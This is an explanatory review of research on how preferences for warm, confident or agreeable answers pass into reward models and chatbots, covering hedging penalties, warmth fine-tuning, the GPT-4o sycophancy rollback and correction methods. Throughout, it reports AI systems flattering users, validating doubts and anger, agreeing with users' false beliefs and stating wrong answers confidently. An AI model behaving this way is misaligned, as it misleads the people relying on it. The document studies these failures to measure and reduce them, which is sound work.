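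The reward models' accuracy at ranking a correct answer above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the unhedged one higher, which could teach a chatbot to state wrong answers confidently. People also preferred confident answers in all three collections of votes that Findeis and colleagues analysed, so the preference seems to carry over from raters to reward models. It is unclear whether it becomes stronger in the models, because no people judged the pairs in this test.

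Fein and colleagues also tested whether the reward models would favour a user's wrong answer. They kept only questions that a reward model got right on its own, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

This doesn't contradict the finding on flattery. Flattering a user's opinion about modern art may be harmless, but agreeing with a wrong answer is an error. The wrong answer can also be chosen without any warm wording, so this test measures deference to the user's claim rather than a preference about tone.

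### How a weak preference can grow

Reward models usually learn their scores the same way as Arena's basic ranking, so a response that scores d higher than another should win with probability σ(d). Suppose raters choose the friendlier of two otherwise equal responses 55% of the time. The friendlier response should then score 0.2 higher, because σ(0.2) = 0.55. If a developer generates such pairs and trains a chatbot on whichever response scores higher, every training example will favor the friendlier response, even though raters chose it only 55% of the time.

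Real responses also differ in other ways. If those differences make each response's score vary with a standard deviation of 1, the friendly one wins only about 56% of the time. A weak preference therefore grows most when the responses are otherwise similar, as with the apology in safety grading. But even a small advantage can add up if the developer repeats the process, since each new version of the chatbot starts out friendlier than the last.

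### Models trained to sound warmer

Warm training examples can lead a model to make more errors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the chatbot's replies in real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models (GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and two sizes of Llama) on the new replies. This method uses no reward model, so the experiment tests how warm training examples affect a chatbot, but not whether raters' preferences would lead to such examples.

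An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), describes a fairly small training set of 1,617 conversations. Two passes through the data produced most of the gain in warmth, according to a GPT-2 measure like the one Cheng and colleagues used on preference data. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

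The warm models' error rates were higher on all four tests, by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is above all four test averages, so it probably describes particular models or conditions.

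The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 points |
| An emotion | 8.9 points |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

(The figures come from several analyses, and one of them puts the gap for plain questions at 6.8 points.)

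A user might state a false belief by writing, "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The original models also made more mistakes when users stated false beliefs, and the 11 points are in addition to that increase. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap between the warm and original models, so the warm models did not have a general problem with emotional messages.

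### Separating warmth from fine-tuning

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so to test whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Depending on the model and condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The cold models always did better than the warm ones, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions. This is good evidence that fine-tuning alone did not cause the losses.

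Other checks ruled out simpler explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but after adjusting for length their error rate was still 7.0 points higher. They refused harmful requests about as often as before and scored about as well on MMLU and school mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. So the warm models had generally kept their knowledge and skills but used them less reliably in conversation.

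Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. If the warm rewrites also contradicted users less often or left out caveats, the models may have learned to do that directly, rather than as a side effect of learning warmth. One could test this by having people remove any rewrites that changed the substance, then repeating the training.

The other doubt is whether the grader marked warm answers down for their tone. GPT-4o graded the answers on the four main tests, and other model graders have penalised a cheerful tone. Such a bias could help explain why there was little loss on MMLU and school mathematics, where each answer is a definite option or number. Ibrahim and colleagues checked GPT-4o's marks against human ones, so grader bias is unlikely to explain the whole loss. Rewriting the warm answers in a neutral tone before marking them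 would show whether it explains any of the loss.

Telling a model to be warm can have a similar effect without any training. When the researchers did this in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) for three of the models, errors rose by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama if the user stated a false belief. The effect was generally smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning.

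### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case in a deployed product is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

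In the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT responses. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

This OpenAI update is the closest real example of users' preferences shaping a chatbot through a reward. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because the update combined several changes, including newer data and changes to how the model used memory. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model too agreeable and validating. Its account concerns agreement and validation more than courtesy, so it doesn't show that rewarding a polite tone would have had the same result.

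OpenAI released the update after automated evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured sycophancy.

### Retraining or editing the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with new training examples. They took pairs in which neither response had a certain feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the response raters had rejected, so that the feature appeared only in rejected responses. They then trained the reward models to keep preferring the response raters had chosen.

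When they did this for length, jargon and vagueness together, the reward models chose jargon in just over 23% of pairs, down from 47.5% and close to people's 20.9%. They chose longer wording in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1% but still well above people's 33.7%. Accuracy on a general test of reward models fell by only about 0.9%.

The method did not help with flattery. A separate correction lowered the rate at which the reward models chose flattering responses by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 22.8 to a rise of 6.9. Disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen flattery slightly less often than people did, so lowering that rate further could not bring them closer to people.

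Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. They averaged a reward model's activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference as a direction p of length 1. They then removed this direction from the activations h of each new response:

h_corrected = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, this removes the entire component along p. The correction reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models and left their average accuracy on a general test at 70.1%. Afterwards, each reward model tended to favour direct answers on questions it could answer correctly and hedged answers on questions it got wrong. This is close to ideal, since hedging should signal real doubt.

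The same approach failed for agreement with users, because it could not stop a reward model from supporting users' wrong answers without also making it support fewer of their right ones or causing some other loss. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful information inside the reward model. A user's suggestion is often correct, so it can help a reward model judge answers.

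Corrections can also go too far. Fein and colleagues tested several newer reward models trained on data chosen to prevent a preference for long responses. The models penalised long correct answers and sometimes ranked a shorter wrong one higher.

### Rewards with visible weights

Another approach is to build a reward whose parts a developer can read and change. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how its models should behave. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores a response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

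reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

Here s is the score on a criterion and w is its weight. A positive weight rewards the behaviour and a negative one penalises it.

The researchers had three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) rank responses with the constitution as a guide, then fitted a separate set of reward weights to each model's rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, so the weight on sycophancy should have been negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS but near zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma, so a written principle was not enough to keep the preference for sycophancy out of the reward.

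Because many of the criteria overlap, the fitting may have given sycophancy a positive weight to offset a large negative weight on a similar criterion, such as overly soft feedback. The positive weight therefore doesn't prove that Gemma favored sycophancy for its own sake. The rankings also came from language models, so this result doesn't measure human preferences.

Because the weight was visible, Gaebler and colleagues could change it to a penalty. They used the altered reward to pick the best of several responses to each prompt, then trained the model on those. To test the trained model, they asked it to rate the same poem or mathematical solution from 1 to 5 after the user said they liked it or disliked it. A model that isn't sycophantic should give the same average rating in both cases.

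The penalty substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. It also worked for written arguments, which were not in the training examples. But some gap remained even with strong penalties. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of it to inaccurate scoring, because a strong penalty can still favour a sycophantic response if the scorer does not detect it.

They also tried a more general fix, which constrains the sign of each weight before fitting. Desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights, but the rankings still determine the sizes. For Gemma, this means sycophancy can't increase the reward, but it won't necessarily reduce it, since the weight can be zero. Repeating the analyses with these constraints gave broadly similar results. Neither fix covers behaviour outside the criteria, so a model could still be rewarded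 for a flattering habit that no criterion describes.

### Direct tests and inferences

The clearest test of the full path from preference labels to trained model concerns gender rather than tone. Gaebler and colleagues changed a growing share of preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. They trained ordinary reward models on these labels and used them to choose training examples for a language model. The more biased the labels, the more often the trained model gave stereotyped recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. When the researchers used their weighted criteria as the reward instead, the trained models changed little.

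This is direct evidence that biased labels can affect a trained model through a reward model. There seems to be no similar experiment on politeness or warmth. There is somewhat more evidence about agreement with users, since Gaebler and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against preference models could sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy. For tone, researchers have separately compared people with reward models and shown that warm training examples can make a chatbot less accurate. The claim that raters' taste for warmth would produce the same loss of accuracy is an inference.

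Researchers could test this by repeating the gender experiment with tone. They would take pairs of equally accurate responses, change 0%, 10%, 20% or more of the labels to favour the warmer response, and train a reward model and then a chatbot on each version. Measuring warmth and errors at each stage would show where the preference grows and whether errors increase with it.

Some results have held across model families. Training models to be warmer increased errors in the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT families, and gender bias transferred similarly in Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. But the size of a bias in one model can't be assumed to be the same in another. Three of Fein and colleagues' reward models were trained the same way from different language models, and they sided with mistaken users 24%, 31% and 43% of the time.

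A correction that works in one reward model may not carry over to another either. Fein and colleagues measured how well the confidence level that a reward model favoured ("low", "medium" or "high") correlated with its accuracy. Removing the directions linked to confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in a Qwen reward model, but the same change at the same strength lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in a Llama one.

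Almost no research has tested whether tone preferences transfer between languages. Bharadwaj and colleagues used only English questions, and Verhoeven and colleagues used the English part of Community Alignment. PRISM contains a few responses in other languages, and the reward models were much worse at predicting unseen choices when people preferred one of these non-English responses. This is reason to doubt that a reward model trained mostly on English would judge Hindi or Spanish responses the same way, but it doesn't show what would happen to a preference for politeness.
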